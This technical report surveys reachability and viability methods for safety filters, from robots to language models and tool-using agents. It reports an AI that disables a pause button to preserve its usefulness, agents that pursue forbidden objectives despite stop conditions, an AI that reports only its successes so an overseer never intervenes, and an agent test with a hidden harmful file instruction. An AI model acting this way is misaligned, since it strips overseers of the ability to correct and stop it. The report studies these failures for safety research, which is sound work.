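Heitzig and Potham tested the method in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from the square they wanted to reach. The AI did not know which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, because this let the person reach more squares.

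In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a similar measure from stated principles and analyse how an AI that raises it would behave. Such an AI sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys. If a person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time and slightly prefers to get things done sooner, one confirmation raises their ability to get what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, because the person may also make a mistake when confirming.

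In most versions of the model, the AI keeps a pause button working but disables a button that would destroy the AI, because people would permanently lose its help. It may also disable the pause button if it expects people to use it often or considers its own help very valuable. An AI that maximises people's power can therefore shrink their intervention set, and it has a stronger reason to do so the more they depend on it.

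They suggest reducing this dependence by making the AI plan as if it might start acting randomly, or even against people's power, at any time. They also mention using the measure as a limit, so that the AI can pursue another task as long as people's long-term power never falls below its starting level. This is a viability constraint, and its viability kernel may be empty.

### When the model of people is wrong

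All these methods depend on assumptions about people as well as the AI. The computed robust kernel, for example, is too large if the operator brakes more weakly than the analyst assumed.

In the off-switch game, the robot also needs an estimate of how often the human errs. Suppose a robot is 95% sure that its action is good, and the human errs 2% of the time, but the robot believes the rate is 10%. The robot acts at once for an expected value of 9.0, although deferring would be worth 9.3. Nayebi's AI would wait in this case, but he proves that an AI can be corrigible and still do more harm than good. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that the human stops the AI whenever stopping is better.

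The human power measure uses a number β for how reliably people choose what they want. With ζ = 2, the AI offers a person about e^β − 1 options, so it offers fewer if it underestimates β. If β is 3 but the AI estimates it as 2, the person gets about 6 options instead of 19.

### Options that exist only on paper

An option is of little use if people cannot find it, understand it or bring themselves to use it. The power measure partly accounts for this. For a person with β = 2, six options give about 1.1 bits of power. An AI that maximised the number of available actions would offer 100 options if it could, but this would lower the person's power to −1 bit, because they would rarely pick the option they wanted.

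Nayebi's switch-access score depends on whether the switch would work if someone pressed it, not on whether anyone would press it. His truthfulness score requires every message to be true, but the AI can leave out relevant facts. An AI that reports only its successes could therefore score well on both while giving the overseer no reason to press the switch. Clark describes the extreme case as a veto that still exists formally but has no force.

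Conversely, a system sometimes carries on after people tell it to stop. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, found that AI agents often continued toward a forbidden objective despite explicit safety conditions. A robust kernel has the same weakness if the analyst lists "stop" as one of the human's controls without checking that it works.

### Whose options count

The cart example treats "the human" as one person. Suppose two operators can each push with a strength of 0.5 and the AI with 0.2. If the operators agree, their combined strength of 1 can keep many carts on the track. If one pushes with the AI, the other faces a combined push of 0.7 and the robust kernel is empty. The off-switch game also has a single human, so it leaves open whose decision the robot should accept when two people disagree.

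Heitzig and Potham address the conflict directly by combining the power of different people into one number:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI(s)), summed over people

Here I(s) is one person's power, and ξ sets how strongly the measure favours those with the least. With ξ = 1, if two people start with two options each and one is left with only one, no gain for the other can make up for the loss. If three people start with two options each, the AI would accept that loss if the other two each ended up with more than four.

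A larger ξ gives more protection to a person's last choice. If everyone starts with two options, the AI would not take away one person's last choice for any gain to k others, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting that choice against gains to 8 billion others takes a ξ of about 33. At that setting, the AI would give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the fewest options.

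## Where computation fails as the number of dimensions grows

The cart has two state variables, so a grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 cells. With three variables the grid has a million cells, and with six it has a trillion. Storing one single-precision number for each of those trillion cells would take about 4 terabytes. Engineers call this growth the curse of dimensionality. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 variables, a position and a speed for each joint.

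Faster hardware helps only a little. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, November 2026) describes a solver for graphics processors. On a single workstation card, it solves a three-variable pursuit problem with 51 points per axis in 9 milliseconds. A four-variable problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and 0.22 seconds with 51. A robot can therefore recompute a small safe set while it moves, for example when the wind changes, instead of relying on one computed before the mission.

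But with 51 points per axis, each additional variable multiplies the work by 51. If the time per cell stayed the same, five variables would take 11 seconds, six would take almost 10 minutes, and ten would take more than a century.

Coarse grids also make the answer depend on details of the program. With default settings, the unsafe set in the four-variable problem was 7.1% to 7.5% smaller than the one a standard solver computed on the same grid. The two programs smoothed the solution differently and made different assumptions about what lies beyond the grid's edge. When Weekly and Bayen matched these settings, the difference fell below 1%.

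### The cost depends on the question

Some questions can be answered without a grid of states. For example, an analyst can estimate the basin share of a fixed policy just by running the policy from random starting states, as Hellmann and colleagues did for a power grid with 472 variables.

Finding out whether *some* control would succeed is harder, because a failed run rules out only the control that was tried. A cart that leaves the centre at speed 1.41 stays on the track only if it brakes fully all the way. Suppose a program chooses at random between full left, no push and full right every 0.1 units of time. It would have to choose full braking 14 times in a row, which happens about once in 4.8 million tries. After a thousand failures, an analyst might wrongly conclude that no control could keep the cart on the track.

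A single successful run proves that its starting state is viable for the length of the run. Random controls can therefore give an inner estimate of the safe set, but they cannot show that a state lies outside it.

With a disturbance, even a successful run proves little, because the same policy may fail against a different disturbance. Disturbances also greatly increase the number of possible policies. With three possible pushes and no gusts, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 control sequences of ten steps. If one of two gusts follows each push, a policy has to specify a push for each of 1,023 possible histories, so there are 3¹⁰²³ policies. A grid method avoids listing them by storing and reusing one answer per state, but it needs a cell for every state.

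Even for a fixed policy, sampling can miss rare failures, just as it can miss very small basins.

An analyst can sometimes use the structure of a question to split a large problem into small ones. Weekly and Bayen simulated six drones fighting wildfires in shifting wind. The drones' positions make up 12 variables, but the analysis only had to find which drone could reach each place first. One two-variable computation was enough for the whole fleet, because only one drone had to arrive and the drones did not affect each other.

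Avoiding several obstacles does not split into separate problems this way. A robot may be able to avoid one obstacle by turning left and another by turning right, but be unable to avoid both. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, tested a method that computed a safe set for each obstacle separately and kept only the states in all of them. Even with accurate sets for the individual obstacles, a simulated car collided in 1.3% of runs in scenes with dead ends.

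### What the hardness results rule out

Some difficulties would remain on any computer. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden switches, like a thermostat that turns a heater on and off. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Thomas Henzinger and others that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine for every such system whether it can reach a given set.

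Checking a neural network is difficult even when it isn't controlling a moving system. The task is to decide whether any input in a given range leads to an output in a given range. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve the task for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Checking a controller in operation is harder still, because each output affects the next input.

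These results rule out a general method that is always exact or, for networks, one that is both always exact and always fast. A method can still work if it is limited to a particular system, limited to a restricted class of systems, or allowed to sometimes return "unknown". Kresse and colleagues accept the last two limits. Their verifier encloses the possible states in boxes that may be too large, so a pass proves that the controller is safe, but a fail does not prove that it is unsafe. Their controllers divide the state space into finitely many cells and take a single action in each, so the verifier never has to work out what a network might do over a continuous range of inputs.

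### Enclosures for linear systems

In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state variables and the controls. Heat conduction is linear because heat flows between neighbouring points in proportion to their temperature difference. In 2013, Maidens and colleagues computed viability kernels for a 20-variable model of heat conduction and a 6-variable model of an anaesthetic in children. They considered grids infeasible beyond three or four variables.

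Linearity helps because averages of safe trajectories are also safe. If one control sequence keeps state A within bounds and another does the same for state B, the average of the two sequences keeps the state halfway between A and B within bounds. This requires the constraint set and the set of allowed controls to be convex, meaning each contains the line segment between any two of its points. The kernel is then convex too, so a program can find some points on its boundary and fill in everything between them.

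Maidens and colleagues used this idea in a method that lets the user choose how many boundary points to compute. Another method tracks an ellipsoid, which takes 230 numbers to describe in 20 dimensions. The running time of both methods appeared to grow polynomially with the number of dimensions. The exact method, which uses polytopes, became infeasible above four dimensions.

All three methods work like the removal algorithm, except that they intersect each new set with K instead of with the previous set Vₖ. Both choices give the same result when the sets are exact, but K is better when they are approximate, because K is known exactly and Vₖ already contains errors. Every approximation lies inside the set it replaces, so each state in the final set is viable for the chosen time horizon if the linear model is correct.

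### Neural value functions

For nonlinear systems, a neural network can replace the grid. Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced this approach in 2021 with DeepReach. The network takes a state and a length of time and outputs the safety value V. Training adjusts the network to reduce its error in satisfying the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states. Memory use depends on the size of the network instead of the number of grid cells.

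DeepReach needs new training for every arrangement of obstacles, which takes minutes to hours. A more serious problem is that the network can wrongly classify some states as safe even when its average error is small. A value function usually has creases where the best control switches, for example from left to right, and the equation does not hold in the ordinary sense there. Random training states almost never land exactly on a crease. Jang and Xiao also prove that, without a disturbance, a function with the correct starting values that satisfies the equation everywhere except on such creases can be too high but never too low, so any state it misclassifies is an unsafe one labelled safe.

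They therefore train a function W to satisfy two inequalities instead of the equation:

W(x, τ) ≤ h(x)
max over u of ∇W · f(x, u) − ∂W/∂τ ≥ 0, wherever W ≥ 0

Here h is the margin to failure and τ is the time remaining. If W starts at zero or above, the second inequality ensures that the best control keeps it from falling. The first ensures that the margin is always at least as large as W, so the system never fails. Any function that satisfies both inequalities therefore classifies only safe states as safe. The network's design enforces the first inequality, apart from a slight smoothing of h. Training penalises violations of the second and otherwise pushes W as high as possible, to avoid rejecting too many safe states.

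The network also reads only nearby obstacles, because the robot cannot reach distant ones in the time considered. It can therefore handle a new scene without retraining. Jang and Xiao tested it on a simulated drone with ten state variables, starting from states that each method classified as safe:

| Room | Collisions with DeepReach, trained for each scene | Collisions with Jang and Xiao's network | Share of the reference safe set that their network accepts |
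|---|---|---|---|
| Few obstacles | 0.10% | 0.004% | 99.5% |
| Many obstacles | 0.29% | 0.16% | 79% |
| Nine times the area | 13.2% | 0.025% | 96% |

No grid solution exists for ten variables, so the reference set contains the states from which at least one of about a thousand random control sequences avoided every obstacle. It probably omits some safe states. The collisions show that the network still violates the second inequality in places, and Jang and Xiao do not claim a formal guarantee.

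### Learning the value function from experience

DeepReach and its successors need equations for the system's motion, whereas reinforcement learning needs only examples of a state, an action and the next state. It trains one network to satisfy the discounted equation for V given earlier and a second to find the action that gives the highest value.

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter of this kind for a simulated robot arm, with a written instruction naming the objects to avoid. In a pick-and-place task, the unfiltered arm hit a forbidden object in 76% of 50 scenes. With the filter, it did so in 46%, whether the filter received camera images or the exact positions of the objects. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72% with images and to 48% with exact positions. Poor vision therefore explains only part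 of the remaining failures, since many occurred even with exact positions. The filter also reduced success at the pick-and-place task from 100% to 60% with exact positions.

Discounting also causes errors, because it shrinks the values of distant failures until small network errors can change their sign. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by learning a yes-or-no label in each round. Their method follows the removal algorithm but uses recorded data. In each round, a recorded transition counts as a success if it causes no violation and leads to a state still on the list. A network then estimates the probability of success from each state, and the method removes states whose probability is below a threshold p_min.

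The remaining set provably lies inside the true kernel if outcomes are not random and the network never overestimates the probability by p_min or more. Suppose its estimates are always within 0.05 of the truth, and from every state in some safe region the recorded behaviour stays in that region at least 20% of the time. Any p_min above 0.05 and up to 0.15 then keeps the whole region and removes every doomed state. But the method may drop a viable state if the recorded behaviour rarely or never included the action needed to stay safe from there. The guarantee also requires the error bound to hold at every state, which is hard to check with finite data.

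### Certifying a learned set by sampling

An analyst can test a learned safe set without knowing how accurate the network is. The analyst fixes the set, draws n new states from it at random and runs the learned policy from each. If every run succeeds, the share of states in the set from which the policy fails is below ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ β

Showing that the failure share is below 0.1% with 99.9% confidence takes at least 6,905 successful runs, with no failures. The formula does not contain the number of variables, so the test works in any dimension. But showing that the failure share is below one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 3 million successful runs. If some runs fail, the analyst can keep only states with a higher learned value and test again with new samples. Jang and Xiao assessed their networks with a related procedure that Albert Lin and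 Somil Bansal published in 2023.

The result is an average over the sampled states. If the states that fail make up 0.1% of the set but lie on a route the robot takes every day, the robot will fail much more often than 0.1% of the time. The test also covers only the disturbances that the analyst simulated.

Conformal prediction, another statistical method, sets a threshold from past cases. Suppose an analyst has 99 past runs and a score for each, such as the error in the model's prediction. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1st to 100th when all 100 scores are ranked. The new score therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th smallest old score.

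Kim and colleagues used this method in the rice-pouring task, where an ordinary camera could not show whether the bottle was full. They recorded the predicted probability of failure just before 50 spills and set the filter's threshold so that it should miss about 12% of spills. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, the camera-only filter and the filter with a touch sensor each allowed spills in 14% of trials. With empty bottles, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed pouring in 18% of trials and the filter with the touch sensor in 60%. Calibration had made the camera-only filter cautious enough, but could not provide the missing information about whether the bottle was full.

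### Safety filters for robots that use cameras

A camera image contains too many numbers for a grid, and nobody has an equation for predicting the next image. A latent safety filter therefore uses learned components. An encoder compresses each image into a latent, the short list of numbers described earlier. A world model predicts the next latent from the current one and the robot's action, and a classifier labels latents as safe or failed. Reinforcement learning then finds V from trajectories generated by the world model. While the robot runs, the filter replaces any action whose predicted next latent has too low a value of V.

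The wax experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which a filter with an ordinary camera failed in 85% of trials, used all of these parts. The team recorded 180 trajectories in which a person steered the arm to lift the pan off the hotplate, labelled overheating with a heat camera, and trained the world model and the filter on these data. In the tests, the arm's normal policy held the pan still, so only the filter could prevent overheating.

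The ordinary-camera filter often detected danger in time, but the action it chose usually left the pan on the hotplate because its world model had not learned that lifting the pan reduces the risk. Kim and colleagues then trained another model that received only ordinary images but had to predict the heat images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without a heat camera. It still could not observe the temperature, so it intervened earlier and at more varied temperatures than the filter with the heat camera.

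### How these filters fail

In the wax experiment, the latent did not contain the hazard. A latent can also blur a hazard that the camera does show, which is why a separate latent trained only on safety labels reduced needless refusals in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. The filter with that latent also reached the most goals of the three designs compared, and it left the world model unchanged.

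A world model can also make confident but wrong predictions about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a certain forbidden area. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image, so a filter that relies on this model would allow the car to enter.

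Their remedy is to train several networks to predict the next latent and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure. The filter then steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards. They tested it on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
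| Filter that also avoids unfamiliar situations | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Seo and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the threshold for disagreement. They had only familiar examples to calibrate with, so the guarantee limits how often the filter treats a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses a real hazard.

The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed low there, and the filter that relied on it let the car collide. They instead measure the distance between the latent the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the next image. Recent distances set a radius q, and the filter uses the lowest value of V within q of the predicted latent. In the slippery area,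 the distances grew and the filter steered the car away in time.

They prove that, with high probability for runs like those used in calibration, the share of time steps at which the error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α′ + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ)

Here α and α′ are error rates that the user chooses, λ sets how quickly the radius adapts, and T is the number of steps. With α = 0.1, α′ = 0.05, λ = 0.05 and T = 200, the bound is 24.5%. The bound does not restrict when these steps occur, so they could all come just before a collision. The method would also miss the hazard in the wax experiment, because temperature is absent from both the predicted and the inferred latent and so cannot make them differ.

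Another problem is that V can only be as accurate as the failure labels used to train it. In the six-state system, if the labels counted state 6 as safe and the system could stay there, all six states would appear viable. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether models that process both images and text could provide the labels. They showed eleven models 250 images of failures, such as a knocked-over object, and 250 images without a failure. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy, but it recognised only 56.4% of the failures. Two models labelled every image as safe. Tabbara and colleagues therefore trained their own filter with exact distances from the simulator.

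The table lists the largest systems mentioned in this report for each method. The guarantees hold only under the assumptions described above.

| Method | Number of variables | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Grid solver | 4 in a fraction of a second, about 6 at most | Approaches the true set as the grid becomes finer |
| Enclosures for linear systems | 20 | Every state in the computed set is viable for the chosen time |
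| Sampling a fixed policy | 472 | Basin share with a known standard error |
| Neural value function | 10 | None without further testing |
| Reinforcement learning of the value function | 2,048, computed from images and text | None in general; Wang and Zhang's set lies inside the kernel if the network's errors are small enough |
| Sampling test of a learned set | Any | Limit on the average failure share over the sampled states |
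| Latent filter with conformal prediction | Latents computed from camera images | Limit on one kind of error, such as false alarms or how often predictions are too inaccurate |

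## Applying the methods to language models and tool-using agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picks one and appends it. The text so far is therefore the system's state, just as position and velocity are the cart's. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens, which is too many to list. The text also grows at every step, so the system never returns to an earlier state, and an analyst cannot count how often a given state has led to harm.

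Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, a survey of control theory for generative models, describe four processes nested inside each other. Each has its own state, and someone can influence each of them in a different way:

| Process | One step | State | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A reply and the response to it | Everything exchanged so far | The user's next message |
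| Writing | One token | The text so far | A change in how the next token is picked |
| Passing through the layers | One layer | The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally | A small change to the activations |
| Combining tokens within a layer | One position in the text | A summary of earlier positions | The design of the layer |

In one example, a user asks for a flight to Boston and the model asks whether the user prefers morning or afternoon. This reply is a single step of the conversation, but the model generates it one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through every layer.

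An agent that uses tools also changes things outside the text, such as files or bank balances. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) therefore distinguishes the state of the world from the text through which the agent observes it, and defines failure by what happens in the world. For example, a shopping agent fails if it leaves the user with less money than a month's living costs, even if its messages look harmless.

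As with the cart, the analyst has to decide whose ability is being assessed. The analyst treats a user's message as the control when asking whether users can get the output they want, and as a disturbance when asking whether the system stays safe whatever users write.

### What users can steer a model to

The first control-theoretic accounts of prompting appeared in 2023. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) argued that users can steer a well-trained chatbot to any meaning a sentence can express, and designers can add safeguards that act before the chatbot reaches an undesirable state. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for short prompts that make a model produce a chosen next token. Adding at most ten tokens made the model produce the actual next token of a Wikipedia text at least 97% of the time. Adding four or fewer sometimes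 turned one of the least likely next tokens into the most likely one.

A search can prove that an output is reachable, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is unreachable. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, use random sampling instead, which lets them limit the chance of missing a reachable output. They score each output, for example by its length or formality, and divide the possible scores into N bins. Starting from one opening of a conversation, they draw m random sequences of user messages and record which bins the outputs fall into. The recorded bins are an estimate of the forward reachable set, the outcomes possible from that opening.

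If a random conversation lands in a bin with probability p, all m conversations miss that bin with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one bin of probability p or more is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this chance below δ, Cheng and colleagues require

m ≥ max{ N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) }

Suppose a conversation has two possible outcomes, harmless and harmful, and the analyst wants 95% confidence. Then N = 2 and δ = 0.05, and finding every outcome with a probability of at least 0.01 takes 368 conversations. Lowering that threshold to one in a million raises the number to about 3.7 million.

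An analyst who sees no harmful output in 368 conversations can conclude that fewer than 1% of such conversations produce one. That could still mean thousands of cases among a million users. The result is also little evidence about users who search for harmful outputs, because they don't write messages at random.

Users also need to reach an outcome from most openings, not just from one. Cheng and colleagues call an outcome α-controllable if it is reachable, with probability at least p, from a share of at least 1 − α of openings. They sample k openings, estimate the reachable bins for each, and keep only the bins that appear every time. If those estimates are right, a bin that falls short of the required share survives with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. The second theorem requires

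k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α)

Here ε is the limit on the total weight of bins kept by mistake, and δ_C is the accepted chance of exceeding it. A bin's weight is the share of openings from which it is reachable. The overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ, where δ_R is the chance of error in the reachable set for each opening.

With α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and δ_C = 0.025, for example, the analyst needs 64 openings. For an overall confidence of 95%, δ_R must then be about 0.0004. With ten bins and p = 0.01, each opening needs 1,007 conversations, for a total of about 64,000. Neither theorem depends on the size of the model, but the number of conversations needed rises quickly when outcomes are rare or there are many bins.

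### The formality experiment

Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories with a given formality between 0 and 1, and a separate neural network scored each story's formality. If a story missed the target, they told the model in the next message whether it was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. Each conversation had five turns, and α was 0.1.

Without examples in the first message, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns, and all three tended to write too formally. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot, following a story that was too formal with one that was too informal, even though the feedback included the exact size of the error.

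A model that can reach every score may still miss the one a user requests. In a test of Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, given no examples, the larger models could reach more of the scale. But even the largest missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores chosen at random. Results also varied by task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing even or odd numbers on request but followed requests for formality poorly.

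Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the results without examples as showing that no permitted sequence of messages could push Gemma3-4B's output into the unreached part of the scale. But the theorem shows only that randomly drawn messages rarely lead there, and Cheng and colleagues report that some input can reach the requested scores. Their survey also states that such certificates hold independently of any particular distribution of prompts. The analyst can apply the theorem to any distribution, but each result holds only for the distribution chosen. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not transfer to new distributions of messages or openings, or to a different way of scoring outputs.

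### Predicting harmful text from a model's activations

Sampling whole conversations gives no warning while a model is writing a harmful reply. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) introduces BRT-Align, a method meant to give such a warning. It applies the idea behind latent safety filters for robots to language models, treating the model's activations as the state.

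The state is the set of activations for the latest token at layer 20. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets estimates the probability c that the text so far is offensive, and the margin to failure is 0.5 − c. In their main version, Karnik and Bansal train a small network to satisfy the discounted equation for V given earlier, but without the maximum over controls. The training data come from the language model's own replies, and they assume that the language model always picks the most likely next token, which removes randomness.

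Without that maximum, V describes what the model will write if nobody intervenes. The states with positive V therefore approximate a closed-loop basin, not a viability kernel. A negative value predicts offensive text, but steering may still prevent it.

BRT-Align leaves the activations unchanged while V is above a threshold. Otherwise it tries random changes up to a fixed size and applies the one that gives the highest V. This is a safety filter, but it relies on a learned estimate of which changes help.

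For Llama2-7b, the monitor flagged 98% of the replies that ended up offensive and passed 75% of the others. On one of the test sets, about 14% of this model's replies were offensive. If the same accuracy holds there, about three in five alarms would be false. Across five models, the first alarm came on average between the 7th and 12th token, and Karnik and Bansal report an average warning of 7 to 10 tokens. That is too short for a person reading along to react, but the program can pause and wait for a human because the text, unlike a moving cart, does not change during the pause.

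The steering results in the table are for the same version of the method. The first column covers only prompts that led to offensive replies without steering.

| Model | Offensive replies that steering made inoffensive | Inoffensive replies to all prompts, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 85% | 92.0% → 96.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 73% | 90.1% → 95.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 69% | 92.5% → 96.6% |
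| Falcon-7B | 54% | 96.1% → 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 98.1% → 98.3% |

The overall gains are smaller than the first column implies. For gpt-oss-20b, correcting 67% of offensive replies should raise the share of inoffensive ones to about 99.4%, but the measured share is lower. The two columns average over different runs, which may explain part of the difference. Steering may also make some harmless replies offensive.

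The same classifier defines offensive text and is used to test whether steering worked, so a change that only exploits the classifier's errors counts as a success. Steered replies were also less coherent, and one asked how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

Karnik and Bansal do not prove a bound on the network's errors. Their descriptions of harmful text as "guaranteed" or "inevitable" apply only to the exact value function, which nobody has computed. Even a perfect solution of the discounted equation could miss offensive text that is 69 or more tokens away, because their discount factor is 0.99. The activations of one token also leave out much of what determines the next one, because the model uses stored information about every earlier token. Two texts can therefore have similar activations at layer 20 and continue differently.

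Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, use barrier functions, which can give formal guarantees. A barrier function b is positive in the safe set and negative outside it. At each token, their method makes the smallest change to the activations h that satisfies

∇b(h) · u + α b(h) ≥ 0

where u is the rate at which the activations change. Near the edge of the safe set, this prevents b from falling quickly. Tran and colleagues learn b from replies labelled safe or unsafe, and they state that the guarantee depends on whether b captures the intended meaning of safety. The labels apply to whole replies, so every token of an unsafe reply counts as unsafe in training, including its harmless opening words.

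The calculation also assumes that the control can change the activations at any speed and in any direction. Such a system has no momentum, so the control can keep it in the learned safe set from any state in that set, and the viability kernel is the whole set. In an actual model, later tokens also depend on information that the method does not change.

### Learning from what an agent does

An agent's tool call can cause harm even if its text contains nothing offensive, so Pandya and colleagues train a guardrail called ReGuard on the outcomes of actions. A small language model receives a text description of the situation and learns a safety value function and a recovery policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The recovery policy takes over when the value function predicts failure.

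In a driving simulation, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A controller trained with access to the exact state succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%, so the text description alone does not explain most of ReGuard's failures. ReGuard also underestimated risk. It classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy could not prevent failure.

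Pandya and colleagues compared it with a monitor that stops the agent when the next action would cause a failure. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when the monitor stopped the agent, whereas a real car would keep moving. Adding a recovery policy barely helped because the monitor raised the alarm too late, like the one-step monitor in the six-state example.

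In a second test, a shopping cart had to total less than $50 at checkout, and there was time to remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o did equally well without special training, so this test gives little evidence for the method. ReGuard also needs a simulator that reliably reports when an action causes harm, and many agent tasks don't have one.

### A certificate for tool-using agents

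In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) replace the transcript with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory and whether it has permission to write. They do not use the model's activations. The actions are types of tool call, including HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a human.

A filter lists the calls the agent may make in each state. The calculation treats the agent as an opponent that always makes the most dangerous permitted call. Let Vₖ(s) be the greatest probability of harm within k calls from state s. It is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 after HALT. In every other state, V₀ is 0 and

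Vₖ(s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Unlike the safety value function, V is a probability of harm here, so lower is better. The maximum covers every permitted call, so the bound holds for any agent behind the filter, including one that remembers the whole transcript or acts at random. A company can therefore replace the language model without computing a new certificate.

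Nobody knows the probabilities P exactly, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs. For each combination of state and call, the estimate uses n₀ recorded results. With confidence 1 − δ, the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities is at most

β = √( (2/n₀) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ) )

for all R combinations at once, where k is now the number of possible results of the call. The calculation then assumes the most harmful probabilities within this range, by moving up to β/2 of probability from the safest results to the most dangerous.

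Suppose a call can either succeed or fail, and it failed in 10% of 1,000 recorded cases. With 100 combinations and 95% confidence, β is about 0.13, so the calculation uses a failure rate of 16.4%. With 4,000 cases and the same observed rate, it uses 13.2%.

The analyst must fix n₀ before looking at the logs and use exactly the first n₀ results. Agents choose each call based on earlier results, so the total number of cases depends partly on those results, and the formula does not account for this. If the logs contain too few cases, the calculation uses the worst result on the analyst's list of possible results. The logs therefore need not contain any accidents, as long as the list includes them.

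To build the filter, a program starts by permitting every call, then removes calls, giving priority to those the task rarely needs, until the certified risk is within a chosen budget. This always succeeds because a filter that permits only HALT, though useless, has zero risk.

### The grid and sandbox tests

Baheri and Wei first tested the certificate on a 7-by-7 grid, where they could calculate the true risk. The agent had to travel between opposite corners in at most 16 moves without entering a dangerous block in the middle, and 16% of moves slipped. With logs from 12,000 episodes and a risk budget of 0.10, the certified risk was 0.072 and the true worst-case risk was 0.009. They repeated the procedure with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk was below the certified risk every time.

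The certified risk is eight times the true risk because it allows for every set of probabilities consistent with the logs. The certified risk for the same filter fell to 0.023 with logs from 120,000 episodes. The caution also made the filter block more of the agent's available moves, 50.5% compared with 25.5% if the calculation could have used every recorded result.

The second test used a simulated file system in which the agent had to get confirmation before changing a protected file. The logs came from a scripted agent that never took a dangerous route. A simpler method treated the probabilities estimated from these logs as exact. Because the logs contained no accidents, its risk estimate was zero and it blocked nothing, so an adversarial agent caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter prevented this harm while blocking only 4.2% of the possible combinations of state and call. Another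 method, which blocked every combination that appeared fewer than ten times in the logs, was also safe but blocked 80.2%.

They then ran seven controllers behind the filter. One was the scripted agent, and the others were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two levels of randomness. Without the filter, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0 to 84.7% across controllers. With it, all 1,050 episodes were safe, 150 for each controller. At 95% confidence, each controller's unsafe rate is therefore at most 2%, and the average rate across the seven is at most 0.29%.

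In some episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to do something harmful. The filter does not have to detect such instructions, because it checks only the agent's call and the current facts.

Blocking a call sometimes also helped the agent complete its task. With randomness switched off, the 3-billion-parameter model completed the task in 3.3% of episodes without the filter and 38.7% with it. This model tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation. When the filter blocked the change and the program prompted the model to choose again, it often requested the confirmation it had skipped. The filter also blocked the smallest model's forbidden calls, but that model kept starting with one and never completed the task.

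### When a fact is missing

The certificate depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The next facts depend only on the current facts and the call | The list leaves out a relevant fact |
| The analyst has listed every possible result of each call | A call has a side effect nobody expected |
| HALT is always safe | The agent stops halfway through a series of linked payments |
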